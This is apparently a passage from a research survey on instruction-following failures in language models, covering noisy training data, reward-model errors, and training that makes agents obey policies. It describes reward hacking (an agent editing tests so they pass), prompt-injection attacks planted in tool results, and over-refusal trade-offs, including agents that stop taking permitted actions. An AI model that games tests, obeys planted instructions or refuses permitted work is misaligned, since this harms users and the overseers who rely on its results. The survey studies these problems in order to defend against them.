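In CompOrca, Glass and Miron measured noncompliance in OpenOrca, a real training set with answers written by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. They found a rate of 1.28%, but counted only examples that a language model judged noncompliant five times out of five. Rates in the dataset's component collections ranged from 0.14% for problems with step-by-step reasoning to 2.06% for a group of reading-comprehension tasks.

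These rates are weak evidence about misplaced constraints, because noncompliance here means something close to refusal. The judge was instructed to label a response "REFUSAL" if it withheld the requested content and "COMPLIANCE" if it attempted the task, "even if the answer is wrong or low-quality", so the rates don't count broken rules about form. Many of the flagged responses were also reasonable, such as a reply that a passage doesn't contain the answer to a question. Training on such a reply wouldn't teach a model to discount instructions.

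The 1.28% is an undercount even by its own definition. When people checked 150 of the examples rated compliant in all five judgements, they found four that weren't. Examples with that unanimous rating make up almost 95% of the dataset. At that rate, the noncompliant ones among them would be about 2.5% of all the data, twice the headline rate. Adding the examples on which the judgements disagreed, most of which people considered noncompliant, would bring the total to 6 or 7%. But four examples are too few for a dependable estimate, and Glass and Miron don't offer one.

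The labels also depend on which model is the judge. A second model, given the same instructions, agreed with only 19.5% of a sample of the unanimous noncompliance labels, mainly because it counted "the text doesn't say" as an answer.

### Judges and rewards that miss violations

In preference tuning, a mismatch arises when a judge favours a response that breaks the rule. In *IF-RewardBench*, people were better at identifying constraints that a response had followed (an F1 score of 0.92) than those it had broken (0.74). An F1 score reaches 1 only if there are no missed cases and no false alarms. A score of 0.74 could mean that people missed about a quarter of the violations, and that about a quarter of those they reported weren't real.

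Reward models can do much worse when the rules are long. *CompliBench* (2026) tested them on conversations in which an automated agent for a healthcare, insurance or airline company had to follow guidelines. At best, the reward models recognized about 60% of compliant turns and detected about 50% of violations, which is close to guessing. The paper suggests that the models had learned from single exchanges and were not prepared for long sets of rules.

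If a reward model with those error rates passed or failed each turn, compliant turns would pass 60% of the time and violations 50%, a gap in expected reward of only 0.1. With the strong penalty used earlier (β = 0.25), the best possible policy would raise compliance from 50% to 60%, compared with 98% for a perfect checker. Actual reward models give graded scores, so this is only a rough estimate.

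General-purpose models also make mistakes as judges, often because they can't tell which rule applies. In *CompliBench*, GPT-5 had matched the turn to the wrong guideline in 57% of its errors on compliant turns and 70% of its errors on violations.

Careful checking doesn't remove every error. Programs checked whether responses in RewardBench 2, a test set for reward models, met precise constraints, and people then verified each example. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) describes an item with a constraint about palindromes of at least five letters, where the answer marked correct fails that constraint. Two of its ten palindromes are too short and one is a misspelled word, while a rejected answer has eight valid ones.

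Training can also reward a model for breaking a rule. Suppose a prompt forbids an agent to edit the tests that its program must pass, but the reward depends only on whether the tests pass. Whenever the agent can't write a working program, it gets a higher reward for editing the tests than for obeying. How often this happens depends on the tasks and on how often the model tries to cheat, so a rate from one training run wouldn't apply to another.

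### System prompts and framings that don't fit

A developer who puts a generic system prompt such as "Be brief and cite your sources" before a million existing answers creates a mismatch with every answer that is long or has no sources. CompOrca's labels can't be used to measure how common such mismatches are, because a long answer without sources still counts as compliant.

An untrue framing is noise only if the response contradicts it. For example, the training answers contradicted Jia and Wu's instruction to ignore the scores. CompOrca doesn't measure untrue framings, but developers who add them on purpose, as in inoculation prompting, can count how often responses contradict them.

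The available figures for how often instructions are unreliable range from about 1% for withheld answers to about 25% for constraints in unfiltered responses from one test. The lower figure is far too low to explain a 30% failure rate by itself. Small amounts of noise can still matter when a strong cue competes with the instruction, as in Kim and colleagues' experiment with 1% of details corrupted. The higher figure could nearly explain the failure rate, but only if developers trained on such responses without removing the failures.

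### Why garbled instructions did little harm

Alajrami and colleagues garbled none, a quarter, half, three-quarters or all of the instructions in their fine-tuning data. Most of the garbled instructions had only about a quarter of their words changed, so the results are weak evidence that extreme noise is harmless. The table shows the largest Llama model's scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam.

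| Instructions garbled in training | Score with clean test instructions | Score with garbled test instructions |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 78.1% | 71.4% |
| 25% | 77.9% | 71.2% |
| 50% | 78.0% | 71.6% |
| 75% | 78.0% | 71.8% |
| 100% | 78.6% | 72.8% |

In another test, the researchers randomly shuffled all the words in every training instruction. A smaller Llama model trained on the shuffled instructions scored 58% on school maths problems, compared with 56% when trained on the originals, a difference within the margin of error.

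These results are consistent with the idea that models learn to give unreliable instructions less weight, because the garbled instructions still matched the answers. If the researchers had instead paired intact instructions with random examples, the instructions would have carried no information about the answers, and the best predictor would have ignored them.

Alajrami and colleagues suggest that varied wording keeps a model from depending on fixed phrases, much as other random variation in training can help it generalize. They also suspect that the models could infer the task from the input. If so, many of the instructions were redundant, and the models may have learned to rely on them less. Tests of knowledge, reasoning and maths would seldom reveal that reduced reliance.

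### Accurate examples that teach the wrong cue

Training data can also make a model misread a request even when every example in the data is correct. In *Chunky Post-Training*, Murray, Qi and colleagues (2026) studied Tülu 3, for which the research institute Ai2 has published all the training data. Developers build such data from separate collections, each meant to teach one behaviour, and a model may learn to treat a collection's incidental features as cues for that behaviour. The table gives four examples.

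| Feature of the prompt | Pattern in the training data | What Tülu 3 does |
|---|---|---|
| Formal words such as "elucidate" | About 85% of the roughly 2,000 uses of "elucidate" come from one set of coding problems | Sometimes writes code that nobody requested |
| LaTeX, a notation for formulas | It appears in 23% of the prompts in one maths collection and 0.07% in the others, and 65% of the answers in that collection use a software tool | Uses the tool 50% more often when a maths question contains LaTeX, although it has no access to the tool and invents the results |
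| The question "When did X invent Y?" | About 250 examples correctly reject a false claim | Sometimes rejects true claims, such as that Benjamin Franklin invented the lightning rod |
| Questions about who made an AI model | 220 examples teach the model that Ai2 made it | Sometimes says that Ai2 made other companies' models |

The question about inventions was too reliable a cue, which is the opposite problem from noise. In that small set of examples, the format was always paired with a rejection, so the model could learn to reject the claim without considering whether it was true.

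Murray and colleagues confirmed this by retraining. When they removed examples of false claims, or added examples of true claims being accepted, the resulting models rejected fewer true claims and still rejected more than 90% of the false ones.

Later training doesn't always remove such habits. Tülu 3 kept inventing tool results even after reinforcement learning on maths problems with checked answers.

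Murray and colleagues also searched for similar failures in commercial models. Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5, asked whether 5 + 8 = 13, replied that this was incorrect and that the correct answer was 5 + 8 = 13. Haiku 4.5 wrongly contradicted the user on 52% of the prompts that the search selected for this failure, and Claude Opus 4.5 did so on 9%. Because the search looked for failures, these rates don't apply to ordinary use. The researchers had no access to the commercial models' training data, so they couldn't trace these failures to particular examples.

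One of their Tülu 3 findings does resemble noise. The data include simple requests with literary answers, and the model sometimes answers simple requests that way. They trace this to low-quality data. But a simple request doesn't explicitly forbid literary style, so this doesn't show a model learning to discount a constraint.

### How often current models break instructions

*MultiVerse* recently tested 12 models as agents on tasks across services such as email and calendars, running each model in five harnesses (the software that connects a model to its tools). The best combination, GPT-6 Astra in a harness called OpenHands, succeeded in 70.0% of attempts. On tasks with added rules of conduct, 30.6% of failed attempts achieved the right outcome and reported it properly but broke a rule.

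Some kinds of rules were harder to follow than others. GPT-6 Astra broke only 1.1% of the rules about when to ask the user for clarification, and Gemini 3.8 Flash broke 1.8% of those about the order of actions. For rules about procedure, such as avoiding redundant tool calls, even the most compliant model, GLM 5.2, broke 10.0%.

Failure rates in everyday use are probably lower than on these tasks, because the task writers kept adding rules until a reference model failed. At least one attempt succeeded on 394 of the 396 tasks, so impossible rules can't explain the results. Rerunning the same model on the same task in the same harness changed the outcome 21.7% of the time, so many failures don't reflect a fixed limit on what the model can do.

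### What the rival explanations predict

Noise is one of several possible reasons for these failures, and each reason predicts a different pattern.

| Explanation | Compliance should fall when | Compliance should recover when |
|---|---|---|
| Misplaced instructions in training | Instructions of that kind were often wrong in training | Worked examples show that the instruction applies |
| Long context | More text separates the instruction from the response | The instruction appears again near the end |
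| Many simultaneous rules | The prompt contains more rules | The rule appears alone |
| Conflicting instructions | Another instruction demands the opposite | The opposing instruction is gone |
| Strong habit | The instruction opposes the usual response | The model has no usual response to that request |
| Unfamiliar kind of rule | The rule differs from those in training | Training includes similar rules |
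| Lack of ability | The rule is hard to satisfy | The rule is easier |

### Long files, conflicting rules and long lists

*Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files* tested some of these predictions in 1,650 sessions with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. A rule in the configuration file required the agent to begin every function it wrote with the comment "// @tracked". The rule is so simple that misunderstanding or inability is unlikely to cause failures. None of the 1,669 functions that agents wrote without the rule contained the comment, so its base rate was zero.

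In the main experiments, with Claude Sonnet 4.6, file length made no clear difference to compliance, which was 60.0% with a 25-line file and 64.0% with a 500-line file. Moving the rule from the top of the file to the bottom lowered compliance from 67.7% to 61.8%, a difference that could be due to chance. Adding a second file that forbade such comments had no detectable effect. Compliance was 64.1% with the conflicting file and 63.7% without it. Longer contexts could still matter, because 500 lines is short compared with what these models can read.

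The task mattered much more. The agent complied in 84.4% of functions when it built a button and 45.1% when it reorganized an existing sidebar. Compliance also fell during sessions in which the agent built an analytics dashboard. In component files, 98% of functions had the comment among the first three functions of a session, 66% among the fourth to fifteenth, and 14% after that.

Misplaced training instructions don't easily explain this pattern. If they were spread evenly across tasks, compliance should be about the same in each. The 98% compliance rate at the start also means the agent initially gave the rule nearly full weight.

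A learned tendency to discount the rule could still contribute to the later decline. Once the agent has left out the comment, its own code becomes evidence that the rule isn't in force, and a model that already discounts the rule needs less evidence to abandon it. The experiment didn't test this. One way to test it would be to show the agent a few of its earlier functions with the missing comments restored.

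Noise could also contribute to the failures that Vasileva found with many simultaneous constraints, if the training answers to prompts with many rules broke more of them. This pattern seems likely when a model wrote the answers.

In some of those failures, the model didn't attempt the task. Vasileva checked what models had written when they failed to avoid a certain letter. In 397 of its 431 failures, GPT-5.4 Pro wrote that the rule was infeasible and used the forbidden letter in that explanation. In 566 of its 628 failures, DeepSeek V4 Pro attempted the task but used the letter by mistake. An automatic checker marks both kinds of response as failures, although GPT-5.4 Pro had clearly taken the rule into account.

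### Instructions that oppose a habit

The evidence that strong habits cause failures is clearer. *One Token Away from Collapse* (2026) reports how often two small models obeyed bans on common words and punctuation. Llama 3.1 8B avoided commas in 99.2% of responses but colons in only 65.8%, while Qwen 2.5 7B avoided colons in 96.7%. Llama was probably able to avoid colons, since English is harder to write without commas than without colons. The paper attributes Llama's failures to headings such as "Step 1:", which the model had learned to use in its answers.

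Misplaced instructions could explain the Llama result only if bans on colons had been much less reliable in its training data than bans on commas. This is possible if, for example, the people or models that wrote the answers also had a habit of using headings. Such a habit can create both the competing response and the mismatched instructions.

In *Task Competence Is Not Instruction Following*, Farajidizaji and Raina (2026) asked models to do the opposite of a familiar task, such as choosing a wrong answer to a multiple-choice question. They counted failures only on questions a model had answered correctly under the normal instruction. They tested five Qwen3.5 models, from 0.8 to 27 billion parameters, without extended reasoning. The table shows how often each model still gave the correct answer when asked for a wrong one.

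| Parameters | Reading comprehension | Science questions |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 billion | 95.7% | 79.8% |
| 2 billion | 98.0% | 92.1% |
| 4 billion | 80.7% | 36.1% |
| 9 billion | 25.1% | 20.1% |
| 27 billion | 4.2% | 0.5% |

Farajidizaji and Raina say the five models were trained with the same recipe after pretraining. If so, the instructions should have been about equally reliable for all of them, and noisy instructions alone can't explain why failures fell from 96% to 4%. The larger models may have understood the unusual request better, or been better at overriding the habit of answering correctly. The researchers note that their measure doesn't show why a model fails.

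Larger models didn't always follow instructions better. When asked to double the answer to an arithmetic problem, the 27-billion-parameter model gave the original answer 17.7% of the time on one dataset, compared with 5.2% for the 9-billion-parameter model. Wording also affected the results, especially for models of intermediate size.

*Inverse IFEval* found similar differences between kinds of request in models from 2025, whose overall English scores ranged from 30% to 76%. DeepSeek-V3.1 followed 72% of requests for code without comments but no requests for deliberately wrong answers. Versions of Qwen3 trained to reason before answering scored higher than versions without reasoning (49% versus 30% at one model size). Failures can therefore depend on how a model uses an instruction when it answers, as well as on what it has learned.

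The researchers attribute these failures to fine-tuning data in which annotators nearly always wrote conventional, well-formatted answers. On this account, unusual requests were rare in training rather than unreliable. They based this explanation on their experience of preparing such data and didn't test it by training models on different data.

Models may also learn particular rules rather than a general ability to follow rules. Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues (2025), in *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following*, found that most models had overfitted to the few kinds of constraint that common tests use. They introduced IFBench, a test with 58 new kinds of constraint, and models often failed to generalize to them. A model that has seen thousands of rules about word counts may still break an unfamiliar rule, even if every instruction in its training was reliable.

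### Has anyone traced a failure to noise?

Zhao, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Strategy Accumulation and Guided Execution for Automated LLM Fine-Tuning*, provide some direct evidence that violations in training data weaken compliance. Their AI agents try many ways of fine-tuning a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model and record what seems to work. Across the runs on a standard test of instruction following, training on unchecked data was associated with weaker learning of constraints, particularly when the data contained many violations or repeated patterns.

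The system later applied this lesson to IFBench by checking its training data with a program. The model's score rose from 17.0% before fine-tuning to 42.0% in the best run. But the system also used reinforcement learning with a reward for satisfying constraints, so the gain may have come partly or mostly from that. Zhao and colleagues say they can't attribute it to the checking alone.

Their evidence comes from small experimental models and shows only that violations and weaker compliance occurred together. Murray and colleagues traced failures of a publicly released model to its training data, but their retraining experiments on inventions dealt with accurate examples that had an accidental pattern. Neither study shows that misplaced constraints caused a deployed model to ignore a constraint.

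Tülu 3 would suit such a test because its data are public. Researchers could choose a rule that the model often breaks, count how many training responses break it, and retrain the model without those examples. If compliance rose by about as much as the count predicts, the removed examples would be the likely cause of the failures. To rule out a general benefit from cleaner or smaller data, researchers would also need to retrain a copy after removing the same number of compliant examples.

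## Training data that keeps constraints weighted correctly

A developer who finds misplaced headings can do more than delete them. Suppose 1,000 fine-tuning examples carry the heading "Answer in one sentence", but 100 of them have long answers. Suppose also that these questions never get one-sentence answers without the heading. The base rate b is then zero, and the compliance formula gives q = p = 0.9.

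The developer could delete the 100 mismatched examples or label each one "old answer". She could also add contrast by repeating every question without the heading and with a long answer. The table shows what a model that fits the data perfectly would do.

| Training data | Examples | Short answers with the heading | Short answers without the heading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 1,000 | 90% | Not determined |
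| Mismatches deleted | 900 | 100% | Not determined |
| Mismatches labelled | 1,000 | 100%, or 0% with the label | Not determined |
| Contrast copies added | 2,000 | 90% | 0% |
| Mismatches deleted, then contrast copies added | 1,800 | 100% | 0% |

The heading's weight is the difference between the last two columns. If every example has the heading, a model can fit the cleaned data by answering everything in one sentence, complying perfectly while giving the heading no weight. The contrast copies prevent this, but they don't remove the noise. Adding correct examples only dilutes the noise, and the developer would need 9,000 more under the heading to reach 99%.

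Deleting and labelling both depend on finding the mismatches. If a checker misses 20 of the 100, deletion raises compliance to 97.8% instead of 100%. Labelling keeps the long answers, which may still teach the model something useful. Deletion discards them, and it can also remove most of the difficult questions if the mismatches cluster there.

### Checking that responses match their constraints

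Deleting responses that violate any constraint can discard most of the data when prompts contain several. Pyatkin and colleagues had five models respond to prompts with up to five constraints each, and checked the responses with programs. Depending on the model, only 6% to 26% of responses met every constraint. If a developer kept only those, easy constraints would be overrepresented in the remaining data.

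*Rufus-Air* (2026), an open recipe for the stages after pretraining, is less wasteful. It drops prompts if a stronger "teacher" model can't produce a passing response in four attempts, or if the model in training already passes more than 80% of the time.

Writing the constraints after the response avoids much of this waste, because describing a response is easier than satisfying seven constraints at once. *Constraint Back-translation Improves Complex Instruction Following of Large Language Models* (Qi, Peng and colleagues, 2024) used Llama 3 70B to list constraints that finished responses already met, and then to check the lists. Programs wrote the constraints that models handle badly, such as word limits. The resulting dataset has 13,500 examples, with an average of 7.1 constraints each.

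Fine-tuning on these examples and ordinary chatbot conversations raised Mistral 7B's average score on IFEval, a test with constraints that programs can check, from 25.2% to 54.5%. Much of the gain may have come from learning to follow instructions at all, since the original model had no instruction tuning. A Mistral model that other researchers trained on constraints and responses from GPT-4 scored 53.9%. The two datasets differed in many ways, but the comparison gives little sign that closer agreement between constraints and responses made a large difference.

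Constraints written this way can also be redundant. If a model used bullet points because the question called for a list, adding "use bullet points" to the prompt gives a learner no new information. A filter from *SEQUOR* (2026), a test of constraints taken from real conversations, could help. *SEQUOR* samples responses to 100 tasks without stating the constraint, and keeps the constraint only if every judge finds that at least 70% of the responses break it. This limits the base rate b to about 0.3, so a perfectly reliable constraint would raise compliance by at least 70 percentage points.

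Developers can also use the checks as rewards. Pyatkin and colleagues trained a version of Tülu 3 this way, using reinforcement learning on prompts that combined ordinary requests with constraints. Its score rose from 81.1% to 92.2% on IFEval and from 25.5% to 44.6% on IFBench, which has unfamiliar constraints. Training with up to five or six constraints per prompt worked better than training with fewer, even though the test prompts had at most three.

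But the model's score on AlpacaEval, a test of general response quality, fell from 33.5 to 21.3. Pyatkin and colleagues found that models trained this way tend to prioritize the constraint over the task. If asked for a tiramisu recipe that never repeats a word, the model may follow the rule but write a worse recipe. They suggest adding a reward for general quality.

Programs can't check every constraint, either. *VerIF* (2025) describes a set of 22,000 examples in which 77.7% of the constraints concern content, style or format, which simple code often can't verify. Developers have to check these with judges that make mistakes.

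Ignoring the constraints in training can also hurt performance. According to the *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026), over half of the tasks for coding agents earned no reward because the model broke a rule in the system prompt before anyone evaluated its code. The developers added artificial system prompts to the tasks before generating training examples. They varied the number of rules in the prompts and how strictly they filtered the results. The best versions improved compliance and the share of coding problems solved.

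### The same request with different right answers

A constraint that always matches its response can still be redundant if the request alone predicts the response. Contrast examples prevent this by pairing the same request with different constraints, such as asking for one sentence in one example and three paragraphs in another.

In *A Closer Look at System Prompt Robustness*, Mu, Lu and colleagues (2025) included this kind of contrast in a larger training set. They collected 1,850 system prompts from two websites where people publish their own chatbots. For each one, a language model wrote roughly five user messages that fitted the prompt and five that conflicted with it, and GPT-4o generated the responses.

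Mu and colleagues then added preference tuning with about 30,000 pairs of responses. In a third of the pairs, the rejected response answered the same user message but followed a different system prompt. In another third, it answered a version of the request with looser constraints. In the rest, it was a poor response from a weaker model. The table shows the scores of a Llama 3 model with eight billion parameters.

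| Test | Fine-tuning with generic system prompts | Fine-tuning with realistic system prompts | Realistic prompts and preference tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten user messages | 38.9% | 46.0% | 64.9% |
| Distracting examples of other tasks | 21.2% | 24.6% | 66.7% |
| Precise constraints in the system prompt | 52.1% | 59.4% | 77.9% |
| Rules that the user tries to override | 62.9% | 72.9% | 72.7% |
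| Guarding an access code | 65.7% | 73.1% | 77.1% |

The researchers didn't test the three kinds of preference pair separately, so it isn't known how much contrast contributed. Preference tuning also had side effects, including a drop from 63.9% to 54.9% in a Qwen model's score on guarding an access code.

*Policy-Verified Self-Training* (Yu, 2026) provides better evidence about which rejected examples matter. In the experiment, agents use software tools to handle banking, travel and office tasks. Some of the text the tools return contains planted instructions, such as a request to send money to an attacker. A program called a gate checks each action against a written policy, such as a rule that the agent may pay only recipients whom the user named or who appear in the account's history.

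A gate normally just blocks forbidden actions, but Yu also used its verdicts as training data. The agent attempted each training task several times, and Yu first fine-tuned it on the attempts that succeeded without breaking the policy. Yu then used preference tuning to compare these attempts with ones that broke the policy, which were cut off right after the forbidden action.

On new tasks, the share of attempts containing a forbidden action fell from 37.3% to 10.2% for a Qwen model with four billion parameters and from 37.2% to 10.3% for one with eight billion.

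Yu trained the larger model with different rejected examples to find out what caused the improvement. The violation rate after training was 31.9% when the rejected attempts were failures without any forbidden action, and 20.2% when 55% of them contained one. Preference tuning therefore did little by itself, and the benefit came from examples that showed what the policy forbids.

### Testing permitted and forbidden actions in pairs

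An agent could reach a low violation rate by never using the restricted tools. To check for this, Yu built 41 tests that start partway through a task and have the agent take the next step, at a point where it could use the same tool in a permitted or forbidden way. For instance, it could pay someone the user named or someone named only in a planted message.

| Model | Permitted action | Forbidden action | Neither |
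|---|---|---|---|
| 4 billion parameters, before training | 14.6% | 19.5% | 65.9% |
| 4 billion parameters, after training | 24.4% | 0% | 75.6% |
| 8 billion parameters, before training | 19.5% | 56.1% | 24.4% |
| 8 billion parameters, after training | 24.4% | 0% | 75.6% |

Permitted actions became slightly more common, so both models learned to distinguish some of them from forbidden ones. If they had only learned to avoid the tools, they would have stopped taking permitted actions as well. Thirteen of the 41 starting points also appeared in the larger model's rejected training examples, but none appeared in the smaller model's.

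However, the larger model's permitted actions were all payments or emails. It withheld every hotel reservation and calendar event. In the full travel tasks, it stopped creating calendar events, and its success rate fell from 33.3% to 16.7%, although its average over all tasks rose slightly. The smaller model's average success rate fell from 48.6% to 38.0%.

Yu traces this to the balance of examples. A model that sees a tool mostly in forbidden uses can lower its loss by avoiding the tool, without learning the rule. Yu limited each tool's forbidden examples to twice the number of permitted ones. This raised the larger model's average success to 43.9% with a violation rate of 11.0%, but travel tasks didn't improve. A training set therefore needs both permitted and forbidden uses of each tool, though including both may not be enough.

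### Constraints that oppose a habit

Contrasting examples are most informative when the constraint goes against what the model would usually do. The model then gives the right answer a low probability, which produces a large training error that it can reduce only by using the constraint.

In many of Mu and colleagues' training messages, the model can predict the right response only by using the system prompt. One system prompt describes a duck in Baltimore's harbour that may only quack and act like a duck, and the user asks for its opinion on geopolitics. Without the system prompt, the expected answer would be an essay.

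The same idea applies when a passage contradicts facts a model has stored. *Beyond Black-Box Interventions* (2025) compares ways to make models follow such passages. On questions with several altered facts, preference tuning towards answers faithful to the passage raised a Llama 3.1 model's score from 28.0 to 76.9 out of 100. But a specialized prompt raised it to 67.4 with no training, so the model could already use the passages much better than it normally did. After the same preference tuning, a Qwen3 model scored 59.6, which suggests that the effect depends on the model or the training settings.

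Training on conflicts can damage other abilities. Goyal and colleagues found that adding false facts to fine-tuning data lowered accuracy on ordinary reading questions. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Dancing in Chains*, found a similar trade-off between following instructions and staying faithful to supplied passages. When they trained a model to stick to supplied passages and then tuned it on open-ended instructions, its faithfulness score on summaries and free-form answers fell from 0.82 to 0.55. When they trained an instruction-tuned model on passages, its instruction-following score fell by 37.9%. Shorter answers explained only part of that drop.

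Training on a mix of both kinds of data helped. Wu and colleagues got better results by having the model trained on this mix write new responses, scoring them for instruction following and faithfulness, and fine-tuning on the best. Fine-tuning on only 8,000 examples improved faithfulness by up to 18.8% over mixing alone, while instruction-following scores held steady.

### Marking where an instruction comes from

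A model can give an instruction the right weight in each situation only if something in the prompt distinguishes the situations, such as a source tag, special token or chat template.

A mark is useful only if training teaches the model to use it. When Mu and colleagues added a signal to each token to identify its source, the Llama model's score on handwritten messages rose from 46.0% to 50.6%, but its score on precise constraints fell from 59.4% to 55.7%. The preference data had a much larger effect than the signal.

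In 2024, researchers at OpenAI proposed training models on an "instruction hierarchy", which ranks instructions by their source. Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), in *IH-Challenge*, state the current version formally. Let $B_0$ be the set of all possible responses and $C_i$ the set that satisfies the instructions of source i, going from the system message to the application's developer, the user and finally tools. The acceptable responses after each source are

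$$B_i = \begin{cases} B_{i-1}\cap C_i & \text{if some response is in both sets}\\ B_{i-1} & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

If the system message requires French and the user asks for one sentence, the acceptable responses are single French sentences. If a web page then contains an instruction to answer in German, no response can satisfy all three, so the model should ignore the web page's instruction. The model should fully follow an instruction from a lower-ranked source unless it conflicts with higher-ranked ones, in which case the model should ignore it entirely.

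Guo and colleagues trained GPT-5 Mini to follow simple rules, such as never revealing a PIN. A second model wrote messages designed to make GPT-5 Mini break the rules, and a program checked each response. Across 16 tests, the average share of responses that respected the higher-ranked instruction rose from 84.1% to 94.1%. People offered bonuses for getting the model to break the rules succeeded on 11.7% of tasks, down from 36.2%. Chat quality declined slightly.

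More sources of instructions create more conflicts for the training data to cover. *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) adds settings for individual users and uses five levels in total, so ten pairs of sources can disagree.

*Improving Instruction Hierarchy by Learning from Goal-Goal Conflicts* (Chen, Kariyappa et al., 2026) uses examples in which a model can tell which instruction to follow only by its source. In one, the system message asks the model to put the user's message inside a pair of tags, while the user asks it to swap uppercase and lowercase letters in the system message. If the two instructions trade places, the right answer changes, so a model can't succeed by learning to favor one kind of instruction.

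The researchers produced 9,544 such examples with programs that computed the right answers. They measured performance with a conflicting instruction as a percentage of performance without one. After preference tuning, this percentage rose by 34.3 points for a Qwen model and 19.4 for a Gemma model on realistic tasks unlike the training examples. When the examples were added to an existing set of conflicts, the percentage was 18.0 and 10.5 points higher than with the existing set alone. The combined set was two and a half times as large, so its size may account for some of that gain.

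### When a constraint gets too much weight

Training can also make a model too obedient. Guo and colleagues included harmless requests that looked forbidden in their training data, such as a request for a password that the system message had marked as not confidential. Without these examples, the model resisted conflicting instructions slightly better, with an average score of 0.957 instead of 0.941. But its score for avoiding needless refusals fell from 0.950 to 0.831, and its helpfulness on safety-related requests fell from 0.773 to 0.613. A developer who measured only resistance to conflicting instructions would have missed these losses and chosen the model trained without the examples.

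OpenAI included the harmless requests in training and describes the model as useful overall "without collapsing into over-refusal", and these scores support that description. Chen and colleagues trained without such examples, and some of their models did better with a conflicting instruction than without one. They interpret this as excessive defensiveness and recommend adding examples without conflicts.

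Models can also give too much weight to users' mistakes. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) found that models gave in to a challenge more often when the user named a specific wrong answer. Training that rewards a model for adopting whatever the prompt states would probably make this worse. *Beyond Black-Box Interventions* proposes marking statements that contradict the model's stored knowledge and training the model to pay them more attention. This helps when the statements are correct, but the mark doesn't show whether they are.

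Ranking sources doesn't fully solve the problem of planted instructions. In one of Chen and colleagues' tests, the user asked an agent to inspect search results for earbuds, and a product description told the agent to also search for graphics cards. The agent could do both, so the formal rule above would allow the extra search. But the agent should leave it out because the user never asked for it. A model therefore has to judge whether an instruction applies, even when it conflicts with no other instruction.

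This is why training should target the reliability of each source in use. Users may mean 99% of the instructions they type but want an agent to follow perhaps 2% of those on web pages, so no single weight suits both. The consequences of a mistake matter too. If obeying a genuine request to email a file gains 1 unit and obeying a planted one loses 50, the agent should send the file only if the request is more than 98% likely to be genuine. Much weaker evidence would be enough for a request to use a larger font.

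### Whether some noise is useful

The evidence seems mixed on whether to leave a little noise in the training data. Nguyen and colleagues' networks learned to disregard wrong descriptions only if some training descriptions were irrelevant, but a similarly small share of corrupted details made Kim and colleagues' network rely more on its memory than on the prompt.

Nguyen and colleagues' prompts often contained worked examples that showed that a description was irrelevant, so a network could learn when to disregard one. Nothing in Kim and colleagues' prompts identified which details had been altered, so the network could only learn to rely less on every detail. Developers who want a model to recognize exceptions should therefore include ones it can identify from the prompt, such as an instruction inside an email that the user wants translated, and remove mismatches it has no way to identify.

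Varied wording can also be useful, though it isn't noise in this sense. *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026) describes methods that train a model on many paraphrases of the same request so that its response depends less on the phrasing.

### Rules that must always hold

A model should follow some rules more reliably than they were followed in its training data. Suppose a company's rule against paying strangers appears in 1,000 training transcripts and is broken in ten of them. A model that reproduces those frequencies will break the rule in 1% of similar cases. If it handles 10,000 such cases a day, it will make about 100 forbidden payments a day. The company meant the rule to hold every time, so the ten violations are mistakes rather than exceptions the rule allows.

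Reliability still matters for deciding whether a text really is the company's rule and whether it applies to the case. Once both are established, the rule's weight shouldn't depend on how often earlier agents obeyed it.

Reinforcement learning can build in this distinction. *HIPO* (Chen, Luo et al., 2026) treats compliance with the system prompt as a requirement and maximizes usefulness to the user only among policies that meet it. Methods of this kind typically raise the penalty for violations while compliance is below the required level. HIPO's method improved both compliance and usefulness in Qwen, Phi and Llama models. However, a trained model still assigns some probability to forbidden responses, and a requirement on average compliance can't guarantee that every response complies.

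A gate can block a forbidden action however likely the model is to choose it. Yu tested a gate before and after training. On the untrained model, it stopped every attack that would otherwise have succeeded, but lowered task success from 35.5% to 32.2%. After training, it intervened in 8.8% of attempts, down from 39.2%.

A gate with poorly written rules can block legitimate actions. Yu's gate blocked an agent from creating a calendar event for a user who had written "add an event", because "add" wasn't on its list of twelve words for requesting a change. When such a gate also labels training data, its mistakes become mismatched examples. In 26 of 71 successful training attempts that the gate marked as violations, it had blocked the action the user wanted. Yu recommends running a model's successful attempts through the gate before training, to find the legitimate actions it would block.
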